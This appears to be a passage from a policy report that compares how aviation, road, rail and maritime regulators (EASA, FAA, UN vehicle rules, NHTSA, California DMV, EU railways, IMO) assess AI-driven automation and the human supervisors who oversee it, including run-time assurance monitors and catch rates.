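The ethics block covers matters such as unfair bias and the loss of human skills. EASA has also set an objective that Level 2 systems must not manipulate their users or encourage attachment. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck from the agency, shows over-reliance moving from the ethics block to the human-factors block. This is sensible because a controller who trusts an agent too much is mainly a safety problem.

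The human-factors block is the most relevant to oversight. It builds on the 2024 concept paper. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) summarises the concept paper's objectives, which cover explanations, human-AI teaming, interfaces, and the management of errors, failures and workload. The table gives the concept paper's main ideas, with invented examples.

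| Topic | What the developer should provide | Example for an air traffic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Reasons that arrive when the user needs them, in a suitable amount of detail | Before a turn, the display shows which aircraft the agent is avoiding |
| Shared understanding | Ways for the user to see how the system interprets the situation | The display shows that the agent expects a flight to level off at 31,000 feet |
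| Cross-checks | A request for the user's confirmation where procedures require one | The agent asks before sending an aircraft into a neighbouring sector |
| Sharing of tasks | A way to move tasks between the system and the user | The controller takes back two aircraft near a storm |
| User errors | A design that makes mistakes less likely and easier to correct | The display highlights the selected aircraft before an instruction goes out |
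| System failures | A diagnosis, and the information the user needs to respond | The agent reports that it has lost radar data for part of the sector |

These features are useful, and several would help a controller notice an error. But the objectives in the table mostly describe what a developer should build. None sets a minimum share of errors that users must catch, and a developer could meet them all without measuring a miss rate. The provisions on errors mainly concern the user's mistakes, and those on failures mainly concern faults the system can detect, so an agent that confidently gives a bad instruction doesn't fit well under either.

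EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A seeded-error test would be a good way for applicants to answer.

Pilots' organisations think the proposal gives AI too much authority. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that rules should not appear to grant an AI system even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), its joint position with the international pilots' federation, says that AI must support pilots and never replace them. Pilots have jobs at stake, but their concern about unclear authority is reasonable, because at Level 2B both the agent and the person can make decisions, and an accident investigator may struggle to establish which was in charge.

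The proposal is not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, but it does not appear to have been published by early December. The second proposal matters most for an agent in a control room, because EASA's terms of reference for the task list the European regulations on controller licensing, air traffic services and ground equipment among those the task may affect.

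EASA's Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3, released in June 2026, extends to Level 3 operations in which the human user may be remote or "not present". With nobody present, the agent in the earlier example would have to issue a tenth as many unsafe instructions to be as safe as it was with a controller who caught 90% of them. The paper is guidance, not a rule. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA does not appear to have issued a final version.

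### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Among other things, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it with a button or a similar procedure, and stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 does not apply directly to certified aviation products. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the Commission must consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in areas such as airworthiness and air traffic management. The practical duty will therefore come from aviation rules such as those that follow NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as its response to that part of the Act.

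This indirect route lets EASA adapt the requirements, and some of them need adapting. A stop button makes sense for a machine that is safe when it stands still. If a controller stops an air traffic agent, the aircraft keep flying at 450 knots and she has to separate them herself. An aviation version of the rule should cover both whether the button works and the state of the traffic when she takes over.

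The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, but this does not seem to have changed how the Act applies to aviation. In September 2026 EASA still described Article 108 as the link between the Act and aviation law. The European Commission's original proposal for the package would have added the same "taken into account" wording to more parts of aviation law, including those on aircrew and air traffic controllers. Article 14 would then have applied to those parts too, but only indirectly.

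### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned system stops changing before it enters service, so its designer can test the version that will fly. A learning system continues to adapt in operation, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The FAA wants separate assurance methods for each and plans to begin with lower-risk uses.

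The distinction is less clear for an agent built on a language model. Its parameters may be frozen while the surrounding software stores notes and feeds them back into later prompts. In the San Francisco Bay experiment, models gave worse replies under some instructions when given their own earlier replies, although nobody had retrained them. A developer who wants to call such an agent "learned" should at least fix what it can retain and test it after long use.

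The FAA also insists on treating AI as a tool. Under its roadmap, an AI system cannot be a co-pilot or crew member, and when a task moves from a person to automation, responsibility for it shifts to the system's designer. EASA speaks more readily of people and AI working as a team. The FAA's language makes it clearer who is accountable, but its approach leaves a gap in oversight because it treats problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors issues unless AI adds a new risk. The 737 MAX showed that the ordinary methods for handling those issues were not good enough.

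The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing the standard that developers would use in practice, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers both aircraft and air traffic systems. According to the committee's 2025 presentation, the first issue will apply only to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to DAL C or its equivalent on the ground. The first issue leaves out human factors and information security. It would also exclude Bluebird's reinforcement-learning agents and most language models, because training a language model usually involves other methods as well.

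| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Levels 1 and 2 | Proposal; comments closed in March |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft guidance; comments closed in August |
| FAA roadmap | AI in aircraft and related systems | A plan, apparently still in its first version |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Fixed, supervised models up to DAL C | Draft; publication target of 31 December |
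| EUROCAE report on human factors | Human-factors concerns about safety-related AI | Draft; publication target of 31 December |

The target for the joint standard had been June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, also lists a report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

### A worked argument: steering down the runway

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, show what an assurance argument for a machine-learning system might look like. The FAA sponsored the work, which was mostly by GE researchers, but the report does not represent FAA policy. In the hypothetical system, three cameras film the runway after touchdown. A neural network for each camera estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A flight computer combines the three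 estimates and steers the aircraft through the autopilot.

The researchers assume that wrong steering could be catastrophic whether or not a pilot can override the system, so it needs DAL A. This is a cautious choice and avoids Boeing's mistake, because the rating doesn't depend on how fast the pilot reacts.

Because they can't trace the network's behaviour to code, they use an approach that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual standards. A developer has to show that the product has three "overarching properties":

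- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe what the product should do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Much of the argument for Intent and Correctness concerns data. For example, the network might misread an image that is slightly tilted or noisy, so the researchers require the training data to include every known variation of this kind, apart from deliberate attacks. They also keep the data used to develop the network separate from the data used to approve it, and require identical processing of images in training, testing and flight.

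Innocuity is harder, because an engineer can find and remove code that serves no requirement in ordinary software, but nobody can do this with part of a neural network. The network may also give a wrong answer to a normal image that differs from its training examples, and it has no way to recognise the mistake. The design therefore puts part of the protection outside the network. If all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight computer must report that it cannot determine the aircraft's position.

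This safeguard doesn't help if all three networks make the same mistake, which is more likely if they share a design and training data. Darkness is an obvious possible cause. The example network learned from about 179,000 simulated images, yet its squared error was four to six times as high at night as in other conditions, so its typical error was at least twice as large. The requirement is also set in cycles instead of seconds. The announcement would come after one second at ten cycles a second, but after ten seconds at one image a second, the rate at which the training images were collected. An aircraft moving at 50 metres a second would travel half a kilometre in those ten seconds. After the announcement, someone or something else has to steer, and the argument includes no evidence that a pilot could take over in time.

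Paul and colleagues present a structure for the argument but do not claim to have shown that the system is safe. They leave open how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data is representative, and how to detect failures in operation. Their example network has only about 2,300 adjustable numbers, while the language model that separated drones over Frisco, a small one for its type, had 7 billion.

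### Run-time assurance

One way to deal with a system that nobody can fully verify is to put a simpler, verified monitor beside it. Engineers call this run-time assurance. For the runway system, it could work like this:

1. Engineers define a safe limit. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the centreline.
2. They give the monitor its own source of position, such as a radio beam aligned with the runway, so that it does not rely on the cameras.
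3. They work out how much room a recovery needs. At 50 metres a second with the nose 3 degrees off, the aircraft drifts sideways at 2.6 metres a second. If the backup takes two seconds to straighten it, the aircraft drifts up to 5.2 metres more.
4. The monitor therefore has to switch control to the backup when the aircraft is no more than 9.8 metres from the centreline, or earlier if the position measurement is imprecise.
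5. The backup, a simple controller that engineers can verify by conventional means, steers until the aircraft stops.

This arrangement can also make approval easier. Under ARP4754B, a developer can assign DAL A to one part of a system and a level as low as C to another if the two parts are independent and both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. A learned component limited to DAL C could then contribute to a DAL A function if the monitor and backup meet DAL A and are independent of it.

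*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies statistical analysis and monitoring to a similar camera-guided system for uncrewed aircraft, to help it meet EASA's objectives. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-published report on such methods, concludes that AI still needs new standards and certification processes. It recommends more research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI work together.

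A monitor can protect only against dangers that engineers can measure and express as a limit. In air traffic control, it could check each instruction and block any that would bring aircraft too close if no further instruction followed. That check would probably have stopped some of Hawk's seven lapses. A monitor that measured only the current distance between aircraft would have missed all of them, since Hawk never lost separation.

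Other errors are harder to monitor. If a transponder reports the wrong height to both the agent and the monitor, neither will detect that an instruction is dangerous. When the agent fails to give an instruction, as in the case of the language model's "Roger", the monitor has nothing to block. An agent might also send an aircraft that is short of fuel on a long detour while keeping it separated from other traffic. A monitor could catch this only if it had fuel data and engineers had anticipated the case.

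The method also needs a safe backup. Stopping can be the backup for an aircraft on a runway, but not for a sector full of aircraft in flight. If the backup is a human controller, run-time assurance again depends on how quickly she can respond to an alert.

### How approval rules shape the evidence

Under the current plans, the easiest learned system to approve is a frozen model that advises a person on a narrow task. Similarly, under EASA's policy on software tools used by approved organisations, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This makes sense when the verification is real, but it also gives an organisation a reason to describe a quick human review as full verification.

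As a result, approval projects produce little evidence about general-purpose agents. Stroeve and colleagues report that AI for cockpits and air traffic operations rooms is still in research and development, and that no AI system with even a medium level of automation is active in aviation operations. Their assessment framework, designed with certification in mind, excludes adaptive and generative AI.

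Supporters of this caution can point to aviation's safety record. Regulators start with uses where a mistake does limited harm, learn from experience in service, and then consider more demanding uses. If developers cannot say how a language model will behave in an unusual emergency, keeping it away from live traffic is reasonable. The 737 MAX showed that one untested assumption can do serious damage even when engineers fully understand the software.

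Critics could reply that the early steps do not provide the evidence needed for the later ones. Approving each suggestion is a different job from watching an agent act, so ten years of successful advisory tools would provide little evidence of how often controllers would miss an agent's errors while monitoring it. The delay could be long. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, though this is his reading of EASA's plans rather than a statement by the agency. If a well-supervised agent would be safer than an overworked controller, waiting would also delay that improvement in safety.

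The case for caution is stronger for live traffic than for research. Developers do not need a certificate to run a seeded-error test in a simulator or a shadow trial on live data, but they have little commercial reason to pay for either while no regulator has said what result it would accept. EASA could change this before it approves any agent by stating how many seeded errors a test of supervisors should include, how rare they should be, and what miss rate it would accept at each level of severity.

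## Getting approval on roads, railways and at sea

An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before its product carries passengers. An American car maker can start selling its vehicles after declaring that they meet the federal safety standards, whereas in Europe and Japan an authority must first approve each type of vehicle. These arrangements affect how much evidence companies produce, when they produce it and who can see it.

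### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree common technical rules for vehicles, adopted its first rules for cars that do all their own driving. There are two texts, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the other treaty, whose members include the United States and China, and each member decides whether to write it into national law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt it.

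Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

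According to Sidley, a manufacturer has to provide four main kinds of evidence:

- **A safety case** arguing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for.
- **A safety management system** covering the vehicle from design to retirement, with regular internal and independent audits.
- **Test results** from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority can question whether a simulator is realistic and ask for more tests.
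- **Monitoring in service**, including reports to the authority about safety-related events.

The rules contain no numerical pass mark. One requirement is that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The European Commission's 2022 regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an example, while the standard in the UN text is that the vehicle be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed revision to the UN's guidance, under which manufacturers would explain how they define that driver and authorities would not presume any one approach to be better than another.

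The definition of the human driver used for comparison can change how much evidence a manufacturer needs. Waymo's benchmark for average human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to support a claim that its rate is lower. If careful drivers had half as many crashes, it would need 1.6 million miles to support the same claim against them. A reviewer should therefore ask how the manufacturer chose its comparison driver before reading the results.

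The rules are weakest on remote staff. According to a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which means switching off the driving system from a distance. In October 2026 Britain proposed separating remote termination, fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also includes possible new requirements for what a vehicle must do when the remote help it expects does not arrive. San Francisco's power cut showed why such requirements would be useful.

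Some automated cars will still have a person on board who must take over when the system signals. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want the car to hand over control only if that person is physically able to reach the controls and has shown an appropriate response. Otherwise, the car would stop safely. This would be a useful safeguard because it would test whether one driver was ready at one moment, but it would not measure how often drivers in general fail to take over in time.

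According to another British paper, the regulation contains requirements that have no instructions for assessing them. The first authorities to apply the regulation will have to decide what counts as enough evidence. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) sensibly describes the rules as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

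A separate UN regulation, number 156, requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects anything the authority approved, and to go back to the authority if it does. This check is fairly easy when an update changes one function, but some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole driving task, and retraining it could change any part of the car's behaviour. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities oversee the manufacturer's process for managing AI instead of re-approving each new model. This would keep the paperwork manageable, but a good process can still produce a worse model, so the manufacturer would have to test each version thoroughly.

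Monitoring might reveal a worse version of the software before it causes many crashes. The European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that used the distance to the vehicle ahead as a measure of risk. The measure rated a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can provide evidence sooner. However, the records come from human drivers, and the measure may not work as well for software.

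### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires British ministers to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles. A vehicle only as safe as the average driver might not meet the first aim.

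Under the Act, an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also take general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. This duty is broader than remote assistance in the American sense, so an operator who relied entirely on the car's requests for help would have to show that the car reliably detects its own problems.

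The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations, including how many vehicles one person may watch. It does not require operators to measure how often their staff miss a problem, but the regulations could. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Several provisions should improve the evidence after launch. Ministers must monitor how the vehicles perform and publish an annual report, and official inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. The Cruise case showed the value of another provision, which makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

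### Federal oversight in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly afterwards, by investigating possible defects and overseeing recalls. It learns of many problems through a reporting order first issued in 2021.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, requires a company to report a crash involving an automated vehicle within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if they probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone. The order applies if the automated system was active at any point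 in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per day for each violation.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that 67 companies will send about 5,425 initial reports a year on automated vehicles. The agency rejected suggestions to require companies to report mileage and near misses, and to have an independent party verify the reports. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and argues that verification would delay reports and add to the burden.

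That is a reasonable choice for finding defects, but judging remote supervisors also requires counting their successes, which never appear in the crash reports. Suppose a company reports three crashes in which an assistant approved a dangerous manoeuvre. If assistants stopped 27 other dangerous manoeuvres, they missed 10% of the total, but if they stopped 297, they missed 1%.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. If NHTSA agrees, outsiders may be unable to tell whether crashes increased after an update or whether remote staff played a part.

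Several federal changes came in 2026:

- In June NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, called AV STEP, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).
- In July it began a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of the standards body SAE to develop a national performance standard, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported.
- It also started to update its voluntary guidance, last revised in 2017. Remote assistance and safety cases are among the planned chapters.

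Vehicles that do not meet the existing standards, for example because they have no steering wheel, need an exemption. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, on 30 July NHTSA allowed Zoox to operate 2,500 of its unconventional robotaxis for two years under closer oversight. Under the approach in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency can start with tight operating limits and relax them as a system improves. A robotaxi without a steering wheel may therefore get continuing federal scrutiny that a conventional car does not, even if the software in both does the same job.

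### California's permits

States fill part of this gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised rules on 28 April 2026 that require a safety case covering at least 14 subjects before the state grants a permit. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that the DMV will examine the substance of the case and can bring in outside experts. By contrast, manufacturers send safety documents to NHTSA voluntarily, and the agency does not approve them.

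Before offering a commercial service, a company must test first with a driver on board and then without one. For a car, these tests must total at least 100,000 miles. By the rule of three, even 100,000 miles without an injury crash would support only the conclusion that the injury crash rate is below 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's human benchmark. The requirement can therefore keep out an obviously unready vehicle but cannot establish that a vehicle is safer than a human driver.

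The California DMV's adopted rules produce evidence about operations that is missing from federal crash reports. Depending on the permit, companies must report immobilised vehicles, system failures and traffic violations as well as crashes. Local officials can order a fleet to leave an emergency area, and the company must direct its vehicles to do so within two minutes. Remote drivers and remote assistants must meet training and qualification requirements.

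Seven kinds of change to a service require a modified permit, ranging from a new level of automation to new days of operation. The modification can require more test miles and additions to the safety case. Covington's account suggests that a modified permit is needed when what the vehicle does changes, or where or when it does it. A software update that makes the driving better or worse without changing any of these might therefore not need one.

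The rules may not last. The state's Teamsters union has promised to sue, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them. NHTSA wants a national framework to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state laws. A single set of rules would be simpler for companies, but it would produce less evidence if it dropped the mandatory review of safety cases.

### Independent assessment on the railways

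Railways describe automation in five grades. The important step for oversight is from grade 2 to grade 3, because at grade 3 nobody sits at the front watching the track.

| Grade | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight, as on many tramways |
| 1 | Brakes if the train passes a stop signal or goes too fast | Drive the train |
| 2 | Drives between stations | Sit in the cab, watch the track and handle problems |
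| 3 | Drives without anyone in the cab | Travel on board to help with doors and emergencies |
| 4 | Runs the whole train | Watch from a control room |

EU law sets out a common safety method for changing a railway. The company proposing a change first decides whether it affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the technology is, and how easily staff could monitor or reverse the change. For a significant change, the company must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following recognised codes of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk directly. For some technical failures that could kill many people, the method uses the same figure as aviation, 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour.

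An assessment body must then examine how the company applied the method and whether the results are sound. The body must be accredited or officially recognised, but the company appoints it and usually pays it. It may even be a separate unit within the same railway if an authority has recognised its independence. The company also makes the initial decision about whether a change is significant, so the assessor may never see a change that the company wrongly judges to be insignificant.

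Under the method, a company can compare its automated train with an existing system only if the two have similar functions and work in similar conditions. A driverless metro such as Copenhagen's usually runs in tunnels or behind fences, often with doors along the platform edge, and its signalling keeps trains apart, so the train has little need to detect obstacles. On an open line, a train may meet a fallen tree, a person on the track or a lorry stuck on a level crossing, none of which will appear on the signalling system. Years of safe metro service therefore provide almost no evidence about a neural network that has to recognise obstacles.

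Long braking distances make obstacles hard to recognise in time to stop. A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour and slowing by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 1,400 metres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide would be only about 1.4 pixels across in an image 4,000 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree view. A longer lens helps but narrows the view. Human drivers often cannot stop in time either, so a fair test would compare how many collisions the software prevents with how many an attentive driver prevents.

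In the German project AutomatedTrain, Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners are developing trains that can drive themselves, without passengers, between sidings and stations. Starting with empty trains limits the harm an error could do to people on board, but not to people on the track. A successful demonstration would be evidence that the trains can make these trips, but it will take far more data to show that the obstacle detector rarely misses anything.

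In 2023, German railway researchers published OSDaR23, an open dataset to support this kind of work. It contains 204,091 labels marking objects such as people, tracks and signals, but they come from only 45 short sequences, recorded around Hamburg in September 2021. Successive images of the same scene are not independent, so the number of sequences matters more for a safety claim than the number of labels. If a detector made no serious mistake in any of the 45, and they were a fair sample of its working conditions, its true failure rate per sequence could still be as high as 6%. The September recordings also can't be used to test how a detector performs in snow. The dataset can still serve its purpose of helping researchers develop detectors, even if it doesn't support a safety case.

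### Autonomous ships and their remote masters

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for ships that sail with few or no crew on board. Its timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026, a period of gathering experience, and then a mandatory code, adopted by July 2030 and in force from January 2032. Until then, approval depends largely on the flag state, which is the country where the owner registers the ship, and on any country whose waters the ship enters.

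The code sets goals for a ship's systems instead of prescribing a design. An owner must assess the risks, define the conditions in which the ship may operate by itself, and plan what the ship will do if a system or the data link fails. IMO delegates agreed early on that every ship must have a human master, who need not be on board but must be able to intervene when necessary. They also accepted that one master could be responsible for several ships under certain conditions.

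If the master works ashore, the remote operation centre becomes part of the ship's safety arrangements. The code brings the centre within the shipping company's safety management and calls for suitable displays and alarms, reliable communications, and enough qualified staff. An inspector could confirm all of these without learning how often the staff overlook a developing collision.

Remote supervisors at sea usually have more time than air traffic controllers. Two ships heading towards each other at 15 knots each approach at half a nautical mile a minute. If one makes a mistake when they are 6 nautical miles apart, the supervisor has up to 12 minutes before they meet, less the several minutes a large ship may need to manoeuvre. The extra time makes it more plausible that the supervisor can step in successfully, but the long quiet hours between events make it hard to stay vigilant. A master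 with five ships may also have problems on two of them at once, perhaps because the same storm has reached both. A test for remote masters should include simultaneous problems and a lost connection.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | Who reviews it | Is it public? | Must anyone measure the supervisor's performance? | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
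| UN road rules (Regulation 185) | Manufacturer | Approval authority, before sale | Mostly not | No; most kinds of remote support have no definition | Manufacturer decides whether the update affects the approval, and returns to the authority if so |
| Great Britain, roads | Software company and licensed operator | Government, before use | Annual report on performance; safety cases probably not | Not under the Act, though regulations could require it | Company must keep meeting the terms of its authorisation |
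| United States, federal road rules | Manufacturer | Nobody before sale; NHTSA investigates afterwards | Crash reports, with some details withheld | No | No new approval; a recall if there is a safety defect |
| California, roads | Manufacturer | DMV, before each permit | Partly | Remote staff need training and qualifications; no general catch rate | New permit terms if the update involves a listed change |
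| EU railways | Company making the change | Assessment body, and an authority where the law requires approval | Usually not | No; the company may argue from procedures and training | Company decides whether the change is significant |
| Ships (IMO code) | Owner and suppliers | Flag state or an organisation acting for it | Usually not | No; the master must have the means to intervene | Flag state reviews changes that affect the ship's approval |
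| Aviation (EASA's proposals) | Applicant | EASA or a national authority | Usually not | No minimum catch rate | Documented change process, with new approval for major changes |

In every regime, the company that wants to operate the system produces most of the evidence, which is hard to avoid because the company has the data and the engineers. The regimes differ in how soon someone else examines that evidence. A European authority can stop a dangerous car before it reaches the road, whereas NHTSA may have to wait for a crash or a complaint.

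Yet the United States gives outsiders access to more evidence. Anyone can download its crash reports, which is largely why researchers can check Waymo's record. A European safety case may be more thorough, but a reader who cannot see it has to trust the authority that reviewed it. A regulator could combine the two approaches by reviewing the full case in private before approval and then requiring monthly public reports that include mileage, software version and any involvement of remote staff.

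The column on supervisors is the most consistent. None of these regimes appears to set a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. They call for training, suitable equipment or the power to intervene, which are much easier to inspect. A reviewer can still ask for a measured catch rate even if the rules do not mention one. A railway assessor, for example, could refuse to accept that control-room staff will notice a blocked line until the company has tested them.

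Reviews of updates have a similar weakness, because in several regimes the company decides whether its own change is important enough for a new review. When the change is a retrained model, the company may not know how important it is until it has tested the new version. A regulator could ask for results on a fixed set of difficult cases after every update, even one the company considers minor. The regulator would need to keep some of the cases secret, or developers might train the model to pass them.

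Some of these rules are still open to change. NHTSA is taking comments on its planned guidance, including the chapter on remote assistance, until 31 July 2027. The UN group working on the second phase of its rules is considering Britain's paper on remote support.
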